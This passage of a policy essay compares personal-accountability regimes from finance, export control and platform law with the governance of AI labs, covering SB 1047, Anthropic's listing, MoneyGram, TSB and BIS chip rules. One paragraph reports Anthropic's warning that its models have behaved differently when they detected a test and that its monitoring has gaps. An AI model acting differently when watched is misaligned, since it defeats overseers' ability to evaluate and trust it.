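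By the end of the summer, the bill no longer required either oath. Amendments from a committee in the California Assembly removed the limited duty exemption and its certificate. Then, on 15 August, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted changes that followed feedback from industry, notably Anthropic. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the bill would now impose no new criminal liability. The yearly certification became a "statement of compliance" to be sent to the Attorney General.

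Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the result as civil penalties only for false statements to the authorities. That may overstate what was left, because according to the same overview, the amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A false statement about a model that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk might therefore have carried no civil penalty, unless another California law applied.

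The final statement was better in other ways. The signing officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which outside parties they had relied on. This would have shown the Attorney General the chain of internal sign-offs, which Sarbanes-Oxley leaves to each company. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly audit by an independent third party. Section 906 relies mainly on fear of punishment, while the August text relied more on exposing officers who signed without checking properly.

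Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks later. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, so the fight over perjury was probably not the reason. SB 53, which he signed the following year, does not require an officer's certificate. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and any penalty falls on the company.

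### What Anthropic's officers sign now that it is listed

Anthropic has meanwhile acquired certifying officers by another route, going public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

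The first signature requirement came with the Securities Act of 1933, under which the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors must sign the registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood, investors can sue everyone who signed and every director, without proving that anyone lied. An officer escapes liability only by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and had reason to believe what the document stated, which is a much harder test to meet than section 906. The SEC does not share the responsibility, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

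In theory, investors could recover up to the full price of the shares sold, about 27,000 times the largest fine for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act. Real recoveries are far smaller, but the comparison suggests that a lab's lawyers will read its share offering documents more carefully than its RAISE Act filings.

The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates come later, because they accompany periodic reports. Anthropic's amended filing already contained its third-quarter results, so the first certified report will probably be the 2026 annual report, due by the end of March 2027. Under the SEC's usual rules for newly listed companies, the officers can omit the statements about controls over financial reporting from that first certificate. Those statements, and an outside auditor's opinion on the controls, would then come with the 2027 report in early 2028.

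From then on, chief executive Dario Amodei and the finance chief will certify figures like those in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These include quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing.

Section 302 covers any material falsehood in the report, including in the pages on AI risk as well as the accounts. The officers must also vouch for "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring reportable information of every kind to them. The SEC has applied this requirement outside accounting. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included lacking an adequate procedure for collecting and assessing complaints of workplace misconduct. By the same reasoning, a lab could have a securities problem if its safety team found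 something alarming and its procedures never got the finding to the people who write the annual report.

However, the test is whether investors would care, so a danger that falls entirely on the public, with no likely cost to the company, need not appear. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

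A company can also satisfy securities law by admitting a weakness and leaving it in place. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, lists these warnings as evidence that monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. The warnings also protect the officers who sign. If the warnings are accurate and complete, the officers have met their duty to investors, and no securities rule requires them to extend the monitoring.

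Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. Pairing the chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer resembles New York's paired signature, with one person who has the power and one who should have the knowledge. But neither Anthropic officer risks a penalty like the one in section 906.

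Sharma also wants the finance chief to calculate, before each launch, how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customer obligations and pay. No certificate requires this, but a finance chief who had done it would know how much pressure the safety decision was under.

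## Compliance officers and senior managers in finance

An officer who signs a certificate answers for one document, but someone must also make the company follow the rules for the rest of the year. Financial regulators assign that responsibility in two ways. American law usually requires a specialist compliance officer who runs a programme of checks and training. British law makes each of a bank's executives answer for part of the bank. New York's contact rule uses neither approach, but the European Union and India already require compliance officers at large technology companies, and OpenAI will need one for ChatGPT in January.

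### The specialist who runs a programme

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main American law against money laundering, now requires a bank's compliance programme to have at least four parts: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Banks must also report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Suppose a shop owner stays below that threshold by depositing $9,500 in cash on four consecutive days. The bank's software flags the pattern, an analyst looks at the account, and the compliance officer's team decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), normally within 30 days.

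Since a 2020 amendment, responsibility for the programme must stay with people in the United States whom regulators can reach and supervise. A similar clause in an AI law would address part of Eden's complaint about Chinese developers with no American presence, at least for developers willing to register.

The SEC adopted a stronger version for investment funds, Rule 38a-1, in December 2003, after a scandal in which fund managers let favoured customers trade on terms that cost other investors money. A mutual fund usually has no staff of its own. An outside management company runs it, and the fund's chief compliance officer often works for that company, so the officer has to check on their own employer. Most of the rule's text is therefore about protecting the officer.

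| | Bank Secrecy Act officer at a bank | Fund compliance chief under Rule 38a-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | The board designates the officer and approves the written programme | The board, including a majority of its independent directors, approves the officer and the officer's pay |
| Removal | No special protection | Only the board can remove the officer, again with a majority of the independent directors |
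| Independence | Examiners check that the officer has enough authority, independence and resources | Fund and management company staff may not coerce or mislead the officer |
| Access to the board | Regular reports | A written report every year, and at least one private meeting a year with the independent directors |
| Personal exposure | Civil penalties and prosecution for wilful violations | SEC action if the officer causes the fund's violation |

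The private meeting is probably the most useful item in the table. Asking to meet without the managers would itself raise an alarm, so making the meeting compulsory lets a compliance chief mention a worry without accusing anyone.

In 2015 the SEC first used this rule to charge a company with failing to inform a fund board. A BlackRock portfolio manager had founded an energy business that formed a partnership with a company whose shares his funds held. This breached BlackRock's own policy, and BlackRock did not tell the funds' directors. BlackRock paid $12 million, and its compliance chief, Bartholomew Battista, paid $60,000. SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher publicly objected to this case and a similar one. He feared that compliance chiefs would avoid taking responsibility for their firms' policies because the SEC might hold them accountable when a policy failed.

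### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

The case that most frightened American compliance officers began at MoneyGram, whose customers hand over cash at one outlet for someone to collect at another. Fraudsters phoned people, claimed that they had won a lottery or that a relative was in trouble, and told them to send money through MoneyGram. Some outlets took part in the scheme. Thomas Haider was the company's chief compliance officer until 2008. Bethencourt's *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* reports that he had worked there for 16 years when he resigned and that the telemarketing fraud totaled $128 million.

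FinCEN fined Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, $1 million in December 2014, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan went to court to collect it. Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office* traces the case to a court in Minnesota, where Haider argued that the Bank Secrecy Act let the government penalise the company for a bad compliance programme, but not an individual employee. The judge disagreed because the act's general penalty clause covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully breaks it. In May 2017 Haider settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. CM Trade Law's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) described this as apparently the largest penalty FinCEN had imposed on an individual, and its first attempt to penalise one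 for mismanaging a compliance programme. MoneyGram had forfeited $100 million in 2012.

Haider's admissions in the settlement make it possible to judge whether he was the right person to pursue. FinCEN listed three in its statement announcing the settlement. He had failed to cut off particular outlets after receiving strong evidence that they were complicit in fraud, and had failed to put in place a policy for terminating high-risk outlets. He had also organised his departments so that the analysts who wrote suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's totals of complaints against each outlet.

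Sidley's *Former CCO of MoneyGram Settles* (2017) adds that Haider admitted he had direct authority over both departments and the authority to introduce a termination policy. It is hard to see who else could have been at fault on the third point, because both departments answered to him. Responsibility for the first two is less clear. According to Bethencourt's account of the settlement, Haider failed to overcome the sales division's resistance to disciplining outlets. Outlets that handle a lot of fraud also handle a lot of transfers, which salespeople like. FinCEN apparently brought no corresponding case against anyone in sales.

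FinCEN went further in 2020, when it fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the alerts from its monitoring software to match the number of staff available to read them, and LaFontaine's subordinates had warned him about it. An AI lab could make the same mistake by setting its misuse filters to flag only as many cases as its review team can handle.

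### Britain divides a bank among its executives

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that hardly any top bankers had been penalised for the failures of the financial crisis. It started with banks and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets.

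Before an executive starts work, the firm checks their references, criminal record and competence, then applies to the regulators, who can refuse. The law gives the regulators three months to decide. The FCA decided 99.7% of applications within that time in the latest quarter, and 94.7% within two months (FCA, 2026). The PRA cut its median time from 62 days to 28 in the year to February 2026.

Each application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. The regulators prescribe some responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must assign each of these to someone. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, a single document showing all the senior managers, their responsibilities and who reports to whom. If no statement covers the bank's computers, the map should show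 the gap. Banks must also have a compliance head and a money-laundering reporting officer among their senior managers, so the British system includes specialist compliance officers, as the American one does.

A map like this would deal with one of the problems that OpenAI's changes to its safety staff raised earlier, because when a post disappears, the firm has to give its responsibilities to someone else and tell the regulator who that is.

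When something goes wrong, the regulators can hold a manager to account under the "duty of responsibility". The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* and the statute behind it require them to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had originally voted to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but repealed that clause before it took effect.

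Because "reasonable steps" sounds vague, the regulators publish the factors they consider. These include the size and complexity of the business, what the manager knew or ought to have known, what alternatives were open, and whether the manager supervised the people to whom they delegated. The PRA also considers how long the manager had been in the job and how much time there was to act. An operations chief who delegates payments to a qualified deputy, reads a monthly report, notices a growing backlog and asks the board for more staff is probably safe if payments fail the next month. One who received the same reports but never opened them probably is not. The regulators judge conduct, so a manager can fail the test without lying. This gives regulators a lower bar to meet than federal prosecutors face when they charge a chief executive over a false certificate.

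A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a crime and can go to prison for up to seven years, though prosecutors have not yet used the offence.

### Carlos Abarca and the letter from the supplier

The best worked example of the reasonable steps test concerns TSB's move to a new computer system. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on technology belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and operate. SABIS in turn relied on outside suppliers.

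The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, starts from his statement of responsibilities, which made him responsible for information technology and for designing and managing the migration. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for the bank's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his share included the relationship with SABIS. The statement therefore settled in advance the question of individual responsibility, which took years of argument in Haider's case.

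The last weeks went as follows.

- On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were still to come. The letter also referred to confirmations from three critical suppliers, and expected a fourth. TSB did not receive those confirmations directly, and all but one of the four listed unfinished tasks or tests.
- On 12 April TSB gave notice to Lloyds that it would migrate, which ended its fallback option of running a copy of the old system.
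- On 17 April Abarca gave the board a written attestation. One paragraph covered SABIS, and it ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.
- Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April TSB moved its customers across. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and mobile banking all failed, and branches had trouble too. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

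The PRA did not accuse Abarca of dishonesty or recklessness, and he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date. His failure was to treat a supplier's expectation as fact. Although SABIS had struggled with each of the smaller services that went live before the main move, he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed it. He also did not ask for an updated letter once the remaining tests were finished, though either step would have been minor compared with what followed.

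The PRA based Abarca's fine on the £777,356.86 he earned in the tax year before the breach ended. It took 15% of that to reflect the seriousness of the breach, which came to £116,600. He settled early and got 30% off, leaving £81,620, or about a tenth of a year's pay. TSB paid the PRA £18.9 million, and more to the FCA. Abarca was fined nearly five years after the failed weekend.

The central issue in the case was Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. The rule is separate from the duty of responsibility, although its central test is much the same. A safety lead at an AI lab would be in an almost identical position if they told the board that an outside tester was satisfied, relying on a letter written before the tests were over. However, no regulator could fine the safety lead for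 it under the state AI laws.

Cases like Abarca's are rare. The best-known penalties under the regime went to Jes Staley, who ran Barclays, and both concerned his own conduct rather than the running of a department. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to unmask the author of an anonymous letter. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in finance and fined him £1.1 million because he had approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, and Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* expected more fines within two years, but few have followed for careless management.

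### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

The British government is making the regime lighter. In July 2025 it opened a consultation alongside the regulators, who shared its aim of halving the administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. In April 2026 both regulators changed the rules they could change without new legislation.

If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in can do the job for 12 weeks without approval. Firms used to need the regulator's decision within that time, but now they only have to submit a complete application. In exchange, the conduct rules for senior managers apply to the stand-in from the start. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) rejected requests to extend the period to about six months, on the grounds that a long gap weakens accountability and firms should plan for succession.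 Firms can also now send updated statements and maps within a six-month window instead of after each change, which saves paperwork but means the regulator's copy may be out of date.

Larger changes need an act of Parliament, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets them out. For some posts, firms will only have to notify the regulators of an appointment after doing their own checks. The detailed rules on statements of responsibilities will move from statute to the regulators' rulebooks, as will the whole certification regime, under which firms certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) had passed the Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons by late November.

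On 22 October the regulators began consulting on how to use the new freedom. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about £1,650 for each person who would no longer need certifying. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about the move from approval to notification.

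The reforms treat the two halves of the regime very differently, and this seems to be the main lesson from its ten years in operation. Some of the 58 organisations and individuals who responded to the Treasury said that the annual certificate had become a formality and that large firms were carrying out thousands of assessments to little purpose. Far fewer wanted to give up named responsibility at the top, though a large share of the respondents were regulated firms, which have their own reasons for preferring less paperwork. An AI law modelled on Britain's regime would do best to copy only the top layer, a dozen or so people per company.

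### Does naming people change what they do?

There is less evidence that accountability rules change senior managers' behaviour than the amount of regulation would suggest. The PRA published an evaluation of its regime for senior managers in December 2020, based mainly on surveys and interviews with firms and supervisors. Around 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they had reason to give their regulator a favourable answer. Executives may also sincerely believe that they have become more careful without having changed many decisions. The survey had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime, and no banking crisis occurred in those years to test whether behaviour had changed.

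Australia introduced a similar system, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its four largest banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. A broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and reached insurers and pension funds a year later. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed three of the four big banks in 2020. It found adequate frameworks and clearer lines of responsibility but wanted the banks to be more precise about what reasonable steps meant in practice. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, also reported gains in how executives dealt with risk. Their findings are encouraging but, like the British survey, are weakened by depending a good deal on what bankers reported about themselves.

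Chief risk officers measure and limit the risks a bank takes, and they are the nearest thing in finance to a lab's safety lead. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored just over 70 American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks with high scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Higher scores were also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses across the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

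Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the same years and reached a seemingly opposite result. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, they followed 157 large banks and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets or events. They suggest that trading executives may have relaxed because someone else was now responsible for caution. The risk officers also tended to advocate maximising returns for a given level of risk, which is not the same as reducing risk.

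The two findings can both be true. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after a bank created the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured the power and standing that came with it. A bank could appoint a risk officer on modest pay, three levels below the chief executive, and its managers could then feel free to take more risk. That bank would count as having appointed an officer in the first study and would score poorly in the second.

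Neither study settles what caused what. Cautious banks may have chosen to give risk officers more power, and banks that already planned to trade more derivatives may have hired an officer to help them do it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out the first possibility by comparing each bank with itself over time, which accounts for fixed differences between banks but not for a change in attitude that affected both the officer's power and the bank's risk-taking. The officers in these samples also faced no special personal liability, so the results bear more on rank and independence than on the fear of fines. Still, if I had to choose one feature to write into law based on this research, it would be the officer's standing in the company, which a legal duty to appoint somebody doesn't guarantee.

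### The vice president responsible for going to jail

The best-known objection to personal liability is that a company that knows the government wants someone to blame can provide a scapegoat, a "vice president responsible for going to jail". The phrase comes from the criminologist John Braithwaite's *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984). Executives told Braithwaite that such people existed. He concluded that some drug companies arranged their lines of accountability so that a particular vice president would take the blame, and that a willing scapegoat who served loyally could expect to move to a safer vice presidency later.

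An AI lab could easily give the title of chief compliance officer to a lawyer with no say over releases, and a regulator with that lawyer's name on file might stop looking for anyone else.

The American cases give the objection some support. Haider paid a penalty, and the sales staff who resisted him apparently did not. But he had more power than a scapegoat usually has, and he used it badly.

British rules make it harder for a bank to set up a scapegoat. A bank can't make a junior employee answerable for its computer systems, because the post Abarca held must go to the most senior executive responsible for them. The chief executive has a statement of responsibilities too. The FCA also forbids firms to pay an employee's fine, which blocks the most direct way of rewarding a scapegoat, though a firm could still pay a higher salary in advance. The rules can't make regulators pursue every executive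 with assigned responsibilities. Abarca was the only TSB executive they fined over the migration, although the board and several committees had approved it.

The opposite worry is that liability drives away the careful people regulators most want in the job. Several firms told the Treasury that the British framework deters international candidates, particularly Americans. That is some evidence, but those firms were asking for lighter rules, and they also complained about slow approvals and limits on bonuses. Nobody seems to have counted the candidates who turned down a post, or checked whether they were better than those who accepted.

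The short list of cases suggests that the risk of a fine is small, and the reasonable steps test protects a manager who asks questions and keeps records. Liability can also help a careful officer persuade colleagues, since a sales director understands "I could lose my career over this." But people judge a risk by its severity as well as its probability. A three-year ban ends most careers in compliance, and nine years passed between Haider's resignation and his settlement.

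Personal liability would probably deter qualified people more in AI than in banking. Accountants and banking lawyers are plentiful, but few people can judge whether a new model is dangerous, and those few have well-paid alternatives that carry no liability. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting penalties to serious failures and giving the officer the protections of Rule 38a-1.

### Compliance officers reach technology companies

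The EU has already brought the specialist design into technology law. The contact point in article 11 of the Digital Services Act can be a mailbox, but article 41 requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to set up a compliance function independent of their operational staff, with one or more compliance officers and a head. The head must be a senior manager with no conflicting duties and must report directly to the company's top management body, which has to approve any removal in advance. The company gives the head's name and contact details to the European Commission and the national regulator.

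The officers must make sure that the company identifies and reduces its systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. They also organise the yearly independent audit, advise staff and cooperate with the regulators. All of this is close to the fund rule, but the protection against removal is weaker in one respect, because the body that approves it can consist entirely of executives and needs no majority of independent directors. The Act sets no personal fine for the compliance officer, and any penalty falls on the provider.

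On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the top tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services in that tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so it must give the Commission the name of a compliance head at about the same time as it gives New York its three contacts.

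It was not obvious which category ChatGPT belonged in. Under the Act, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, while ChatGPT answers some questions from the web and others from what it learned in training. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) examined the question while the Commission was still deciding. Designation settles the category, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the practical questions to stay open until the Commission begins supervising. The duty to appoint a compliance officer applies to services with many users, so a lab could train a far more dangerous model, use it only internally, and not have to appoint a compliance officer for it under this Act.

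India requires the same kind of officer and adds personal liability. Its 2021 rules for online intermediaries require social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in the country to appoint a senior employee living in India as chief compliance officer. The officer is responsible for the company's compliance and can be personally liable in proceedings over users' content if the company fails to take the care the rules require, though only after a hearing. The company must also appoint a second person to be available to the police at all hours and a third to deal with users' complaints.

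Twitter (now X) tested the rule almost at once. In 2021 it filled the compliance role with a contingent worker supplied by a contractor. The Delhi High Court objected, and the government argued that the company had lost its legal protection against liability for what users posted. By August Twitter had appointed a permanent officer. Companies don't usually put a temporary worker in a role they consider harmless, so the episode suggests that fear of the liability attached to the role led Twitter to choose a less suitable person.

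The Indian rules have no equivalent of the European protections against dismissal or the fund officer's private meeting with directors. An officer in Delhi may therefore have to choose between obeying a government order that seems unlawful and personally risking prosecution, with no guaranteed access to the board in California. The rules do give the government a person to contact. When the IT ministry complained in January 2026 about sexualised images made with X's chatbot Grok, it addressed its letter to X's chief compliance officer.

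## Export control and the question of a compute lead

The US State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, military equipment and the technical data behind them. A company that wants a licence to export any of these must appoint an "empowered official" to sign for it. This official has a protected right to refuse, unlike a compliance officer in Delhi, who can face prosecution without having that right.

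The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates advanced AI chips under a separate set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR have no empowered official, although BIS issued two major rules on AI chips in 2026.

### The official who can refuse to sign

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* (2022) requires the official to be a "US person" (broadly, a citizen, permanent resident or refugee) who meets four conditions.

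- The company applying for the licence, or one of its subsidiaries, directly employs the official in a job with authority over policy or management.
- The company has authorised the official in writing to sign its licence applications.
- The official understands the export laws and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking them.
- The official has independent authority to look into any aspect of a proposed export, to check that it is legal and that the application is accurate, and to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse".

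These conditions prevent most of the token appointments that New York's contact rule allows. A paralegal has no authority over policy, and a contractor like the one Twitter used in India is not a direct employee.

The right to ask questions makes the right to refuse useful. Suppose a company wants to sell military-grade cameras to a foreign buyer, and its sales director says the buyer makes maps. The empowered official can demand the contract and the delivery address, and can decline to sign if they don't match that claim. Without the right to ask, the official would have to sign on trust or refuse without evidence. No rule can guarantee that an official will use the right. Carlos Abarca, for example, had the standing to ask TSB's supplier for a newer letter and didn't.

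The definition doesn't limit how many empowered officials a company can have, so if one refuses to sign a form, the company could take it to a more agreeable one. It also sets no penalty for a company that punishes an official for refusing.

A bigger problem is that empowered officials can only refuse transactions that somebody brings to them. In August 2024 the State Department announced a $200 million settlement with the defence company RTX over 750 alleged violations. In some, staff had misclassified military items as ordinary ones, and in others, employees had carried laptops containing controlled data into countries such as Russia and Iran. AI labs have the same problem with model weights and chip designs, which an employee can move without asking for approval.

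A warning can become evidence against someone who ignores it. John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, took data from a military drone project to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had warned him about it. The warning helped prosecutors show that he had acted wilfully. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

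### What BIS expects instead

Under the EAR the applicant is normally a company. The first box on the licence application form is for a contact person who can answer questions about the application. This contact is more useful than New York's, but the person has no power to refuse, and BIS gets the name only when a company applies.

A few other provisions require a signature. A company that voluntarily discloses a violation must include a certificate from an official with authority to sign it. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance. Under the general rules for such approvals, someone who can legally bind the company, such as a chief executive or company secretary, must sign a promise to follow the conditions and let American officials inspect the site. None of these signers has the empowered official's guaranteed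 right to investigate and refuse.

The most likely reason for the difference is the number of companies involved. Arms makers are a fairly small group and must register with the State Department. The EAR cover nearly every commercial product that leaves the United States, and most of these products need no licence. Requiring a trained official with protected independence at every company that ships laptops would cost a lot and achieve little. That argument is much weaker for companies that handle thousands of the most restricted chips, and BIS could write a rule that applies only to them.

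For everyone else, BIS relies on voluntary guidance. Its export compliance guidelines describe a good programme in eight parts:

- commitment from management
- risk assessment
- export authorisation
- record-keeping
- training
- audits
- a way to handle violations
- a written manual

Companies have a strong reason to follow this advice, since BIS reduces penalties for those with effective programmes. A wilful violation can bring an individual up to 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty for a company can reach twice the value of the transaction. A sensible AI lab would therefore give its export officer all the powers of an empowered official, but it could also take them away, as Anthropic's board could with its Responsible Scaling Officer.

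### Named officers at companies with classified contracts

Companies that handle classified information for the American government have to name more people than arms exporters do. Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rulebook for cleared contractors, requires a senior management official with ultimate authority over the facility's operations. This person appoints a facility security officer in writing to run daily security, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. One employee can hold both posts. A contractor with classified computer systems also needs a security manager for them.

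The senior management official must stay fully informed about the classified work and remains accountable for how the facility runs, even after delegating tasks. This arrangement combines the British banking model, in which an executive answers for an area, with the American one, in which a specialist runs the programme. The government vets both officers for a security clearance, and the contractor must report changes among its key managers. A reorganisation like OpenAI's would require a formal notice if it affected these posts.

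A company that neglects these duties can lose its clearance, and with it the right to do classified work. That is a serious threat to a defence contractor that depends on classified contracts, but less of one to an AI lab that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers.

A lab whose own staff handle classified material for the military would have to appoint these officers, but their legal duties concern the government's secrets. A commercial model is not classified just because it is dangerous, so the facility security officer might be responsible for a single room of government files and have no say over the security of the lab's main model.

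### The January and November chip rules

BIS relaxed one part of its chip policy in January 2026 and tightened another in November. Both rules depend partly on a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

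BIS used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export such chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now judges applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, points out that the change covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses to ship the same chips to China from a third country.

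To qualify, the applicant must make nine certifications. They include a statement that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and evidence that the total performance of the chips shipped to China and Macau is at most half that of the same product shipped to American customers. The applicant must also describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers, and list remote users located in, or with parent companies from, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export.

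Nobody at the exporter is likely to know all of this first-hand. A manufacturing executive knows about factory capacity, but only the Chinese buyer knows who will log in. The exporter can get that information from the buyer, as TSB got its assurances from SABIS. The January rule doesn't require any particular officer to vouch for it, though BIS does get the laboratory's name and address.

BIS expected this rule to add about 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That seems very optimistic for nine certifications that involve a foreign customer's security procedures.

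The November rule deals with chips that Chinese companies rent instead of buying. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling remote computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia full of chips that it could not import. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that sending chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a licence, but Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

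BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, now requires exporters to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

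Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a total TPP above 12 million, or 758 H200s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. At their theoretical maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in the state laws. The November rule therefore covers far smaller amounts of computing than those laws do.

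| | January rule on sales to China | November rule on data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who applies | The company exporting from the United States | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. If a data centre's use changes later, its owner, operator or another party making the transfer |
| Who certifies | The applicant, on nine points, and a laboratory, on the chips' specifications | The applicant, on the licence form |
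| Who checks the customers | The Chinese buyer, whose procedures the applicant describes to BIS | Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories |
| Who reports | The applicant, on its American shipments and the buyer's remote users | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor, when it relies on an exemption for American-owned companies |

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible limits on future exports. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements.

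BIS's summary of the November rule assigns every duty to companies, but its notice names two of the bureau's own officials, one for general questions and one for technical ones, and gives their telephone numbers and email addresses. New York's form for AI developers could usefully require separate general and technical contacts too. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the officials may not be able to explain every choice in it.

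### A lab moves its servers to Malaysia

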